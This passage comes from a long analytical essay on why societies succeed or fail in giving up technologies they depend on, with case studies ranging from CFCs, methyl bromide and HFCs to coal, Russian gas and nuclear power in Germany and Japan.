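| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End of halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and of methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent cut in 1994, end by 1996 | End of halons by 1994, and of carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996; freeze on methyl bromide |

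Trade rules discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. This made it hard for a country to profit by staying out and attracting CFC factories. The original treaty text (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989) exempted any non-member that could show it was obeying the same limits.

The treaty also allowed exemptions for essential uses. Under the procedure described in EPA's *Air programs*, a government nominates a use, a technical panel reviews it, and the members decide at their annual meeting. The members must also consider whether existing stocks or recycled material could meet the need. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because there is no effective alternative, even though rich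 countries stopped making it more than thirty years ago.

For most other users, the change was easier than they had feared. The limits applied to newly made CFCs, so people could keep their refrigerators until they wore out, and technicians could service them with recycled gas. The higher price of substitutes mattered little because a refrigerator needs so little refrigerant. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that most CFCs cost between 50 cents and $1.60 a pound. At $1 a pound, filling a refrigerator that holds half a pound would cost 50 cents, and a tenfold price increase would raise that to $5. New compressors added to the cost, but manufacturers could introduce them with new models.

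Some industries gave up CFCs without waiting for a chemical substitute. DuPont hoped to sell electronics companies a replacement for CFC-113, which they had used to clean circuit boards. Instead, the companies switched to water-based cleaning or to methods that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Makers of foam food packaging also agreed to give up CFCs, at no noticeable cost to consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. A US federal tax that began in 1990 made new CFCs more expensive each year. By early 1993, American production of CFCs and the other most damaging chemicals was more than 40 per cent below the treaty's limits.

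The United States banned most CFC sprays about four years after the first paper, and ended CFC production for refrigeration after 22 years. The availability of substitutes explains much of the gap, but so do scientific uncertainty in the early 1980s and the need to get other countries to join.

### Affordable refrigeration for China and India

When governments negotiated the treaty, industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs. Most Chinese and Indian families did not yet own a refrigerator, and their governments did not want an environmental agreement to prevent them from getting one. *Article 5* of the original treaty, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes, allowed a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person to delay each cut by ten years, provided it stayed below that level.

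This allowance would have let China and India, with about 1.9 billion people between them, use some 570,000 tonnes a year at 0.3 kilograms per person, more than half of what the world was using at the time. It still did not persuade either country to join. The grace period gave them time, but no money for expensive substitutes and no access to the technology for making them. In March 1989, when Europe and the United States agreed on faster cuts, developing countries objected to the cost, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a university timeline.

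The London meeting of 1990 settled the dispute by creating the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into it, and it covers the "incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra amount a poorer country spends by using the new technology instead of the old one. The first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million if China and India joined the Montreal Protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries, including these two, kept their extra ten years and had until 2010 to end CFC production. The industrialised countries promised to help them get access to the technology but refused their request to make companies license it, so the large chemical firms kept control of the substitutes.

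China and India were mostly defending people's chance to buy refrigerators, whereas the mechanisms described earlier, such as sunk capital and loss aversion, mainly lead people to defend what they already have. Expected improvements in living standards can evidently create opposition too. Overcoming that opposition cost $240 million over three years, which was small beside a CFC market worth $2.7 billion a year. It would have cost far more if the substitutes had been unable to keep food cold.

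The fund has grown as the treaty has expanded to cover more chemicals. In 2023 members agreed to provide just under $1 billion over the next three years, the largest sum up to then, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. Technical advisers have estimated that the fund will need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to a UNEP meeting report. Members are due to consider the amount in November 2026.

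### Methyl bromide in the strawberry fields

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that growers inject into soil before planting to kill weeds, diseases and worms. It also carries bromine into the stratosphere, where bromine destroys ozone much as chlorine does. American consumption in 1991 was 25,528 tonnes, the baseline for later cuts. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015), the United States first planned to end production in 2001. In 1998 Congress barred the agency from ending it before 2005, the date the treaty had by then set for rich countries.

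After 2005 growers could still apply for a "critical-use" exemption. To qualify, their government had to find that the loss of methyl bromide would seriously disrupt the market and that no alternative was technically and economically feasible. The government's request then went through the same review as one for an essential use. Wolverton (2014), in *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions*, gives the allowances as shares of the baseline, from which the approximate tonnages in the second column follow:

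| Year | Allowance for all American critical uses, tonnes | Government's request for California strawberries, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 8,200 | 1,087 |
| 2007 | 6,600 | 1,268 |
| 2008 | 5,400 | 1,245 |
| 2009 | 4,300 | 1,065 |
| 2010 | 3,200 | 953 |

Of all growers, California's strawberry farmers kept their exemption longest. By 2014 the total American allowance had fallen to 1.7 per cent of the baseline, or about 430 tonnes, and the government had requested 415 tonnes for California strawberries alone. In 2016, the last year of the strawberry exemption, the allowance was 235 tonnes, for strawberries and cured ham. The government requested exemptions for seventeen industries for 2006, but only for ham for 2017.

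California was slow to replace methyl bromide partly because the state restricted the substitutes. The best alternative combined two other fumigants, and California limited how much of one of them growers could use in each district to protect workers and nearby residents. The state approved another promising replacement, methyl iodide, in December 2010, but its maker withdrew it from the American market in March 2012. California's agriculture and environment departments also reported in a letter that new plant diseases were forcing growers who had switched to alternatives to return to methyl bromide after about three years (CDFA and CalEPA 2012).

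Growers did depend on methyl bromide, but the government probably overestimated how much. For the 2006 season, the Environmental Protection Agency calculated that switching to the best alternative would reduce the harvest by 14 per cent and cut a typical grower's net revenue from $5,484 an acre to $702. Wolverton, an economist at the agency, later found that the yield loss was likely smaller, and that growers adopted alternatives faster, than the agency had assumed. Mayfield and Norman (2012), in *Moving away from methyl bromide*, point to rising yields, acreage and exports as signs that the phase-out did the industry little harm, although the exemptions helped. Growers also had a strong incentive to understate how well the alternatives worked, since they had to reapply for exemptions each year.

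A separate exemption for killing pests in quarantine and before shipment has no end date. It may help explain why Californian growers reported using about 2.7 million pounds (1,200 tonnes) of methyl bromide on their fields in 2015 (California Department of Pesticide Regulation, 2024). Companies had produced or imported only 442 tonnes for critical uses in the whole United States in 2014.

Far more people relied on refrigerators than on Californian strawberries, yet CFC production for refrigeration ended on schedule while strawberry growers got eleven more years. The main CFC producers expected to profit from the change, and millions of buyers shared the cost of new refrigerants. For strawberries, the cost fell on growers of a single crop worth $2.3 billion a year, who were few enough to organise, and the treaty let them ask for more time every year.

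### Kigali and the return of CFC-11

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 members of the treaty met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs but not eliminate them. The Kigali Amendment requires rich countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze their consumption in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states must freeze theirs by 2028 and cut it by 85 per cent by 2047. Very hot countries can also claim an exemption for certain types of air conditioner.

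The amendment took effect in 2019, and more than 160 countries have joined it. Like the 1987 agreement, it gives poorer countries later dates, but it also distinguishes between countries partly by climate. Where summers are dangerously hot, air conditioning protects lives as well as comfort, so people have more to lose if the new equipment works badly or costs too much. The Multilateral Fund now pays for this transition too. At one meeting in 2026, its executive committee approved work worth $111.3 million in 93 countries (Multilateral Fund, *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026).

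Compliance with the older rules has been good but not perfect. By 2018 the treaty had stopped 99 per cent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). That same year, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the rise probably came from illegal production.

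The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise.

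The foam makers had legal substitutes but broke the rules because CFC-11 was cheaper. A small saving was enough to motivate cheating where inspectors were unlikely to notice, even without widespread dependence. Monitoring stations detected the global rise, but they cover only part of the world, and scientists could not locate the source of the remaining emissions. In July 2026 the Multilateral Fund's committee agreed to pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring.

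## Coal, oil and gas

Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so far more depends on them than depended on leaded petrol or CFCs. They are also harder to replace. Refiners could remove the lead from petrol and still sell a fuel that worked, but burning coal, oil or gas always produces carbon dioxide. Capturing it costs too much for most users, so cutting emissions mostly means burning less.

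### Carbon lock-in and committed emissions

In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argues that industrial economies became locked into fossil fuels because their technologies and institutions developed together. Cars, for example, brought motorways and car-dependent suburbs, along with highway departments, fuel duties and colleges that trained engine designers. Unruh calls this a techno-institutional complex. It goes further than Arthur's keyboard example, since no government department depended on typewriter sales for its budget. Unruh thinks such a complex can keep out low-carbon technologies even when they appear to be cheaper, and later suggests that countries may need a push from outside to escape (Unruh, 2002). Seto, Davis and colleagues argue in *Carbon Lock-In* that energy is especially prone to lock-in because the equipment costs so much and lasts for decades.

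One measure of this inertia is committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners run it for a normal working life. For instance, a ten-year-old coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year and will close at forty has committed emissions of 120 million tonnes. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that the world's power stations, factories, vehicles and other energy equipment had committed emissions of about 658 billion tonnes, more than half of it from electricity. Power stations that companies were planning or building would add another 188 billion. For at least an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, the world could emit only 420 to 580 billion tonnes more.

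The estimate depends heavily on how long and how hard owners run their equipment. Tong and colleagues' total for existing equipment ranged from 226 billion to 1,479 billion tonnes under different assumptions. Another study, *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C warming*, calculated a 64 per cent chance of staying below 1.5 °C if owners retired carbon-intensive equipment at the end of its design life.

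Owners can also close plants early or never build them. According to *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals*, completing every proposed coal plant would add 3.6 billion tonnes to annual emissions in 2030. Emissions from coal power were on course to exceed countries' targets for that year by 2.1 billion tonnes, and cancelling only the plants not yet under construction would roughly close the gap. Cancelling a plant before construction costs its owner little, so it is a much cheaper way to cut emissions than closing a ten-year-old plant and giving up thirty years of revenue.

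### The Senate's vote of 1997

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree binding limits on greenhouse gases, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators feared harms such as lost jobs and higher energy and consumer costs. They also opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without limiting those of developing countries in the same period. The resolution's sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

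The resolution had no legal force, but the United States cannot ratify a treaty without the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Kyoto Protocol required the country to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012, although they were already about a tenth above that level. It set no limits on developing countries' emissions. The Clinton administration signed the treaty in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 for the same two reasons the senators had given.

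In 1988 the Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0, although that treaty also gave poorer countries easier terms. Dependence helps explain why the Senate opposed such terms for a climate treaty in 1997. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas in 1997 fossil fuels supplied about 85 per cent of American energy, and wind and solar power almost none. The 1997 vote counts against the idea that richer countries spend more on safety, since the United States was among the richest in the world. But American opposition to climate policy was probably weaker than the vote suggests. Some senators who wanted limits on emissions, including John Kerry, supported the resolution because they wanted developing countries to accept limits too.

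### The French fuel tax

France has included a carbon tax in its fuel duties since 2014. By 2018 the rate had risen from €7 to €44.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. Fuel duties were due to rise in January 2019 by 6.5 cents a litre for diesel and 2.9 cents for petrol. The increase was larger for diesel because the government wanted to end its tax advantage over petrol. For decades that advantage had encouraged French families to buy diesel cars, so many of the people who stood to lose had bought their cars partly because of earlier government policy.

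On 17 November 2018 nearly 300,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across France to protest a planned increase in the carbon tax. On 4 December the prime minister suspended the increase for six months, and the next day the president's office cancelled it for 2019. In 2025 the tax was still at its 2018 level of €44.60 per tonne of CO2.

The increase would have cost 65 euros a year for a driver who used 1,000 litres of diesel. But the price of diesel had already risen by about a fifth over the previous year, mainly because crude oil had become more expensive, and rural drivers often had no bus or train to take instead. Most of the tax revenue went into the general budget, so drivers got nothing they could recognise as compensation.

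A government can compensate people for a carbon tax by sharing out the revenue equally. If the tax costs a poor household €100 a year and a rich one €300, and each receives €200, the poor household ends up €100 better off, even though the tax itself may take a larger share of its income. In a column for VoxEU, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre describe how they surveyed a representative sample of more than 3,000 French people about such a plan shortly after the protests began. About 70 per cent of households would have gained financially, but only 10 per cent of respondents supported the plan, according to a summary by Douenne. Most respondents expected to lose money. In *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, Douenne and Fabre (2020) also found that people wrongly thought the plan would hit the poor hardest and doubted that it would help the environment.

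The survey shows that a government cannot rely on compensation to win support if people don't believe they will be better off overall, though it does not show that drivers were wrong about the 2018 increase, which came with no such payment. The published version of the study, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), found that changing people's beliefs about compensation could substantially increase support. However, a government that has just faced mass protests may struggle to change them.

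### Europe's 2035 limit on new cars

In 2023 the European Union adopted a rule requiring carmakers to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to zero by 2035, which would effectively end sales of new petrol and diesel cars. Drivers could keep their existing cars, as American drivers could when the United States phased out leaded petrol, and carmakers had twelve years to prepare.

In December 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a cut of 90 per cent instead. The main centre-right, centre-left and liberal groups in the European Parliament agreed on a lower figure, 87.5 per cent, in October 2026, according to Padeanu's *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*. The Parliament's environment committee endorsed that figure on 4 November by 48 votes to 30, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid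 industry pressure* (2026).

An 87.5 per cent cut in emissions would allow one new car in eight to run on petrol or diesel, if each emitted as much as the average new car did in 2021. The share could be higher for hybrids, which emit less. Carmakers could use credits for low-carbon European steel to offset 7.5 of the remaining 12.5 percentage points. Under the committee's text, they could also count some small electric cars made in the EU as 1.4 cars each, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU Parliament panel backs lower 2035 car emissions target*.

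None of this is law yet, and the 100 per cent rule stands until Parliament and national governments agree on a change. Motor1's *EU Softens 2035 Combustion Engine Ban, Giving Carmakers More Breathing Room* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is expected to vote in December 2026, before negotiating with national governments.

Carmakers pushed for the revision much harder than motorists did. They could sell electric cars instead, but in 2024 only about 14 per cent of new cars sold in the EU were fully electric, and many cost more than similar petrol cars. Politicians are weakening the limit nine years before it takes effect, so they are responding to expected losses. The long notice gave the industry time to lobby as well as to adapt. Even so, a cut of 87.5 per cent would still be a severe restriction on one of the most widely owned machines in Europe.

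### The end of coal power in Britain

Coal produced about two-fifths of Britain's electricity in 2012. On 30 September 2024 the country's last coal-fired power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, shut down.

European limits on air pollution pushed many old plants to close by the end of 2015, because their owners decided that cleaning them up was not worth the money. In April 2013 the British government also introduced a tax on power-station fuels, on top of the price that generators paid for European emission permits. By 2015 the tax was about £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity and a modern gas plant about 0.4, so the tax added about £16 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power but only £7 to the cost of gas power. Coal's share of electricity fell from over a fifth in 2015 to about 9 per cent in 2016.

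In November 2015 ministers announced plans to close all coal plants by 2025, and later brought the date forward to October 2024. The tax and the pollution rules caused most of the fall in coal use, well before the deadline.

Coal had become easy to replace. Generators already owned many gas plants, the government was subsidising wind farms, and demand for electricity was falling. Households didn't need new appliances, and they paid the carbon tax as an unlabelled part of their electricity bills. Most of the miners, who would once have fought hardest for coal, had also lost their jobs. British coal mines employed more than 200,000 people at the start of the 1980s but only a few thousand by 2012. Much of the harm to mining communities had therefore come decades earlier, when mines closed for other reasons.

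The government made one temporary exception in the winter of 2022–23, when it feared a gas shortage and paid for several coal units to stay on standby. It still met the final deadline. But Britain had replaced part of its coal with gas, another fossil fuel, so households paid more when the price of gas soared.

### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas. Germany had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied gas, so it could not quickly import much through its own ports. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, economists and politicians argued over whether Germany could stop buying Russian gas.

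Martin Brudermüller, the chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" The head of an industry-funded research institute warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. Studies paid for by unions and business associations predicted that a cut-off would reduce GDP by 6 to 12 per cent. One of these, *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, which Tom Krebs wrote for the trade union federation, put the loss from disrupted production at 3.2 to 8 per cent and the loss from lower spending at another 2 to 4 per cent.

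In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) expected a much smaller fall in GDP, of 0.5 to 3 per cent. GDP had fallen by 4.5 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it "irresponsible" to rely on such mathematical models, and Germany kept buying Russian gas.

The two sides mainly disagreed about substitution. If firms cannot replace any gas at all, a 20 per cent cut in gas means a 20 per cent cut in output, however little they spend on it. If they can replace even a little, the loss is far smaller. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, illustrate this with a simple model in which gas accounts for 1 per cent of the economy's spending. Let *g* be the gas supply and *y* total output, each as a share of its normal level. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, which means that other inputs can replace gas only with great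 difficulty,

*y* = (0.01 × *g*⁻¹⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/19).

A 10 per cent cut in gas then reduces output by 0.3 per cent, a 20 per cent cut by 2.7 per cent, and a 25 per cent cut by about 6 per cent. The losses grow quickly once firms have used up the easy savings. The model also assumes that every worker and machine stays in use. In a published comment on Moll and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton objected that this assumption rules out a recession.

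Russia itself began reducing gas deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, the lost Russian supply equalled 41 per cent of Germany's normal gas use. Norway, the United States and other suppliers made up 33 percentage points of this. Germans also used 20 per cent less gas, and an amount equal to about 10 per cent of normal use went into storage. Industry cut its use by 26 per cent, and households and small businesses by 17 per cent. BASF, for example, made less ammonia in Germany and imported it instead, partly from its own plants abroad.

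German GDP grew by 1.9 per cent in 2022 as a whole, but shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by almost 20 per cent, while the rest of industry declined only slightly. These figures do not directly measure the cost of losing the gas, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown otherwise. Growth in 2022 was 1.7 percentage points below the government's January forecast of 3.6 per cent, though the war did other damage besides the loss of gas. Moll and colleagues point out that a 12 per cent loss would imply that Germany had been on course for a boom of about 12 per cent.

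The economists were therefore much closer than industry. If the true loss was between 1 and 3 per cent, the highest forecasts were at least four times too large. Two of the three people who wrote the later assessment had helped write the original forecast, so they were judging their own work, but Hamilton also concluded that the forecast was largely correct. Krebs also estimated a production loss of only 1.2 to 3 per cent in an alternative scenario in which Germany could easily replace Russian gas. His main error was to treat that scenario as less likely.

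GDP also understates what people lost. Real wages fell by more in 2022 than in any year since 1950. Neighbouring countries also bore part of the gas shortfall. Hamilton found that Germany's pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but its net imports fell by only 2 billion because it passed less gas on to other countries.

Subsidies moved much of the remaining cost to taxpayers. In September 2022 the government announced a fund of up to €200 billion to support households and firms. Its gas scheme paid each household the difference between the market price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, on 80 per cent of the household's past use. If a family used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rose from 5 to 25 cents, its bill would rise from €500 to €2,500 and it would receive €1,040. Because the payment did not depend on current use, the family would still save 25 cents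 for every kilowatt-hour it cut, compared with 12 cents under a simple 12-cent price cap. Moll and colleagues credit the scheme with preserving the incentive to save gas. But they could not isolate the effect of higher energy prices on other consumer spending, so how much output the subsidies saved remains unknown.

Mild weather explains only about 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours of gas that Germany saved in 2022, or less than 13 per cent. Problems in electricity supply more than offset its effect. Germany could not switch power generation away from gas as planned, because drought reduced hydroelectric output, faults shut down French nuclear reactors, and Germany had closed three of its own reactors at the end of 2021.

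Moll and colleagues also argue that Germany could have managed an embargo on Russian gas from April 2022. Germany ended the winter with about 160 terawatt-hours in storage. Without the roughly 100 it had imported from Russia since April, it would have had about 60 left. But by their figures, a year as cold as 2021 would have used another 61, enough to exhaust that reserve. People would probably have saved more gas if supplies had looked that low, and traders could have imported more in the autumn, when cargoes were being turned away because storage was full. The German government could not have known any of this in March, however.

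Companies had reason to exaggerate their dependence, since many had invested heavily on the assumption that Russian gas would stay cheap. In another comment on the paper, the economist Tarek Hassan pointed out that four weeks after Brudermüller's public warning, BASF's managers told investors that the company was preparing substitutes and could halve its gas use without stopping production.

### Substitutes, prices and who could reverse the decision

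The availability of substitutes explains much of the difference between these cases. British generators could switch to gas and wind, and Germany could buy gas from elsewhere. American senators in 1997 had no comparable replacement for fossil fuels, and many rural French drivers had no other way to get to work. But European carmakers already sell electric cars and are still getting their rule weakened, so a substitute is not enough to prevent resistance to a restriction when it costs more or threatens existing factories.

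People also resist a price rise more when they can see it and blame the government for it. French drivers saw the price of diesel every time they filled up and knew a tax was about to raise it. Few British households knew they were paying a carbon tax on coal power. German gas bills rose far more than French diesel prices, but most Germans blamed Russia, and they received large payments. Compensation seems to matter most when a price rise is large and visible. Britain barely needed it, and Douenne and Fabre's survey suggests that France would have had trouble convincing people that the compensation was real.

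Phasing in a restriction slowly did not reliably protect it. Britain took twelve years to give up coal power, which let generators use other plants as old ones closed. Germany lost most of its Russian gas within months. The French tax rose in small annual steps but still collapsed, and the EU's car rule is weakening despite twelve years' notice. Gradual change lowers the cost of switching but gives opponents more chances to block it.

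Germany differs from the other cases because its government never chose to give up Russian gas. Russia closed the pipeline, so German ministers could not reverse the decision as French ministers could cancel a tax to end a protest. Unruh thought countries might need this kind of outside push. The case is good evidence that Germany could live without Russian gas, but little evidence that an elected government would have chosen to try. The European Union agreed only in December 2025, when most of the gas had already stopped flowing, to ban the remaining imports from Russia by late 2027.

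## Nuclear power in Germany and Japan after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. At the time, nuclear power supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity and about 30 per cent of Japan's. Germany took eight of its 17 reactors offline within days, and within fourteen months none of Japan's 54 reactors was running. These shutdowns look like stronger evidence than anything in the history of leaded petrol, CFCs or coal that a country can quickly give up a technology it relies on.

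### Germany's long exit

Germany had planned to give up nuclear power long before the accident. Protesters had gathered at reactor sites since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country in 1986. In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement. In 2000 that government agreed with the power companies to limit how much more electricity each reactor could produce, so that the last would close in about 2022. It also banned new reactors. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by 8 to 14 years, which moved the last closure into the 2030s.

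The extension lasted only a few months. After the accident, some 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany, and Merkel's government suspended the extension and took eight older reactors offline for tests. By May 2011 it had decided to close those eight permanently and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

Germany gave up nuclear power gradually. The first closures removed about 5 per cent of the country's generating capacity, according to *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020). The remaining nine reactors closed over the next twelve years: one in 2015, one in 2017, one in 2019, three at the end of 2021 and three in 2023. The last three were supplying about 6 per cent of German electricity. When Russia cut off Germany's gas in 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz let them run past their deadline, but only until 15 April 2023. A longer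 extension would have been difficult because their operators, expecting to close them, had ordered no new fuel.

Public opinion had changed by then. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of residents supported the phase-out, but in an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent thought it was the wrong decision.

The reactors' owners fought the closures in court. In 2016 the constitutional court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the companies were entitled to some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

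### What replaced the German reactors

To estimate the cost of the phase-out, economists have to work out how much electricity each German power station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine learning model, a program that finds patterns in data, on hourly records from 2010 to 2017. The model estimates how each station's output varied with electricity demand, fuel prices and other conditions. They then used it to predict every station's hourly output with and without the phase-out. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the closures.

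Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives the average results in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) a year:

| Source | With the phase-out | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |
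| Net exports | 17.2 | 27.4 | −10.2 |

Coal replaced nearly two-thirds of the lost nuclear output. Germany covered about another fifth by exporting less electricity than it otherwise would have. Burning the extra fuel caused around 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12 billion a year, with these deaths accounting for over 70 per cent of it.

The closures raised the wholesale price of electricity from $45.50 to $47.30 per megawatt-hour, an increase that customers would hardly have noticed. If suppliers passed on all of it, a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year would have paid about $6 more.

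The version of the study published in 2022 lowered the estimated cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths still the largest part. This estimate is better because it went through peer review and covers data up to 2019. Closing reactors also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of waste to store, but the economists concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the phase-out worth its cost.

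The extra deaths were hard to see, even in national statistics. Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, but the growth of wind and solar power would have reduced coal use if the reactors had stayed open. The harm therefore came mainly from pollution that would otherwise have stopped. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that the difficulty of seeing these deaths helps explain the phase-out's popularity. Germans who lived through Chernobyl remember the fear of an accident, but nobody can easily trace a death from lung or heart disease to a particular power station.

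The comparison in the table assumes that renewable output would have been the same without the phase-out. If the closures led Germany to build wind and solar farms faster, they did less harm than the table implies. Deschenes reports that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after the economists allowed for this. Energy researcher Mark Delucchi made a different criticism in an email to the environmental news site Grist. He said everyone already knew that coal probably does more harm than nuclear power, and that the more important question is how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term. The study can't answer that question, because it measures the harm from closing reactors when many coal plants were available to replace them. The harm would be smaller in a country with cleaner spare capacity.

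### Japan's fleet stops

Japan's reactors closed without a law requiring it. Each one had to stop for inspection about every thirteen months, and after the accident the government and the governors of the surrounding prefectures would not let it start again. The last reactor stopped in May 2012. Opponents of nuclear power could therefore keep reactors closed without winning a vote for a ban, because supporters had to win approval for each restart.

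Tokyo had rolling blackouts in March 2011, after the earthquake damaged power stations, and that summer the government ordered large electricity users in eastern Japan to cut their peak demand by 15 per cent. Power companies brought old coal, gas and oil plants back into service. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) reports that fossil fuels' share of Japanese electricity rose from 62 to 88 per cent in four years. The economics ministry put the cost of replacing nuclear power at 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014. That was over $30 billion at the exchange rates then, or 0.65 per cent of GDP.

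The Japanese government judged that the region around Osaka, which had got 44 per cent of its power from reactors, could not get through the summer of 2012 without them. Fearing shortages, it let two reactors at the Ohi plant restart that July, and they ran until September 2013. In September 2012 the government proposed to end nuclear power by the 2030s. Business groups objected, and the cabinet stopped short of formally adopting the plan. The Liberal Democrats dropped it after they won the election that December.

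Electricity prices rose throughout Japan between January 2011 and December 2014, by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, 33 per cent in Hokkaido, 29 per cent around Osaka and 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no reactors. Prices elsewhere might have risen by roughly as much as Okinawa's without the shutdown, partly because oil had become more expensive, so the shutdown probably caused more than half of the increase in Tokyo.

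How much a region's electricity prices rose depended on the price of the fuel that replaced nuclear power, as well as on how much the region had relied on reactors. Hokkaido and Shikoku had relied on reactors to a similar degree and had economies of similar size. But prices rose less in Shikoku, where the power company mostly switched to coal, than in Hokkaido, which burned more oil, a more expensive fuel.

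### Deaths in the cold

Neidell and colleagues used these regional differences to test whether higher electricity prices caused deaths. Each region had a single power company, which needed government permission to change its rates. Prices therefore followed the companies' costs rather than monthly changes in demand, which made it easier to isolate the effect of prices on households.

The economists collected monthly figures for the 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. They found that households used less electricity one or two months after a price rise, especially in winter, when most Japanese homes outside the north rely on electric air conditioners for heat. They also found that cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more, and estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014. The 21 cities held 28 per cent of the population, so the national figure would be about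 4,600 if people elsewhere responded similarly.

For comparison, the evacuation around Fukushima caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and one projection put eventual deaths from radiation at 130. Neidell and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the decision to stop the reactors had probably caused more deaths than the accident. The published version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but drops this comparison from its summary. The comparison does not settle whether the decision was wrong, because the shutdown was meant to prevent another accident, and the deaths from the first one do not measure that risk.

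The deaths also depended on who paid for the imported fuel. Japan could have kept its reactors closed and subsidised winter heating, much as Germany later subsidised gas. Taxpayers would then have borne more of the cost, and fewer people would have had reason to turn down the heating.

### Why the lights stayed on

Nuclear power was deeply embedded in both countries, but consumers did not depend on it much as long as other power stations had spare capacity. Electricity from a coal plant works the same as electricity from a reactor, so nobody had to replace an appliance or learn a new skill. Germany had been exporting electricity before the accident, and Japan could reopen old fossil-fuel plants. French motorists facing a higher fuel tax, by contrast, had no alternative as convenient.

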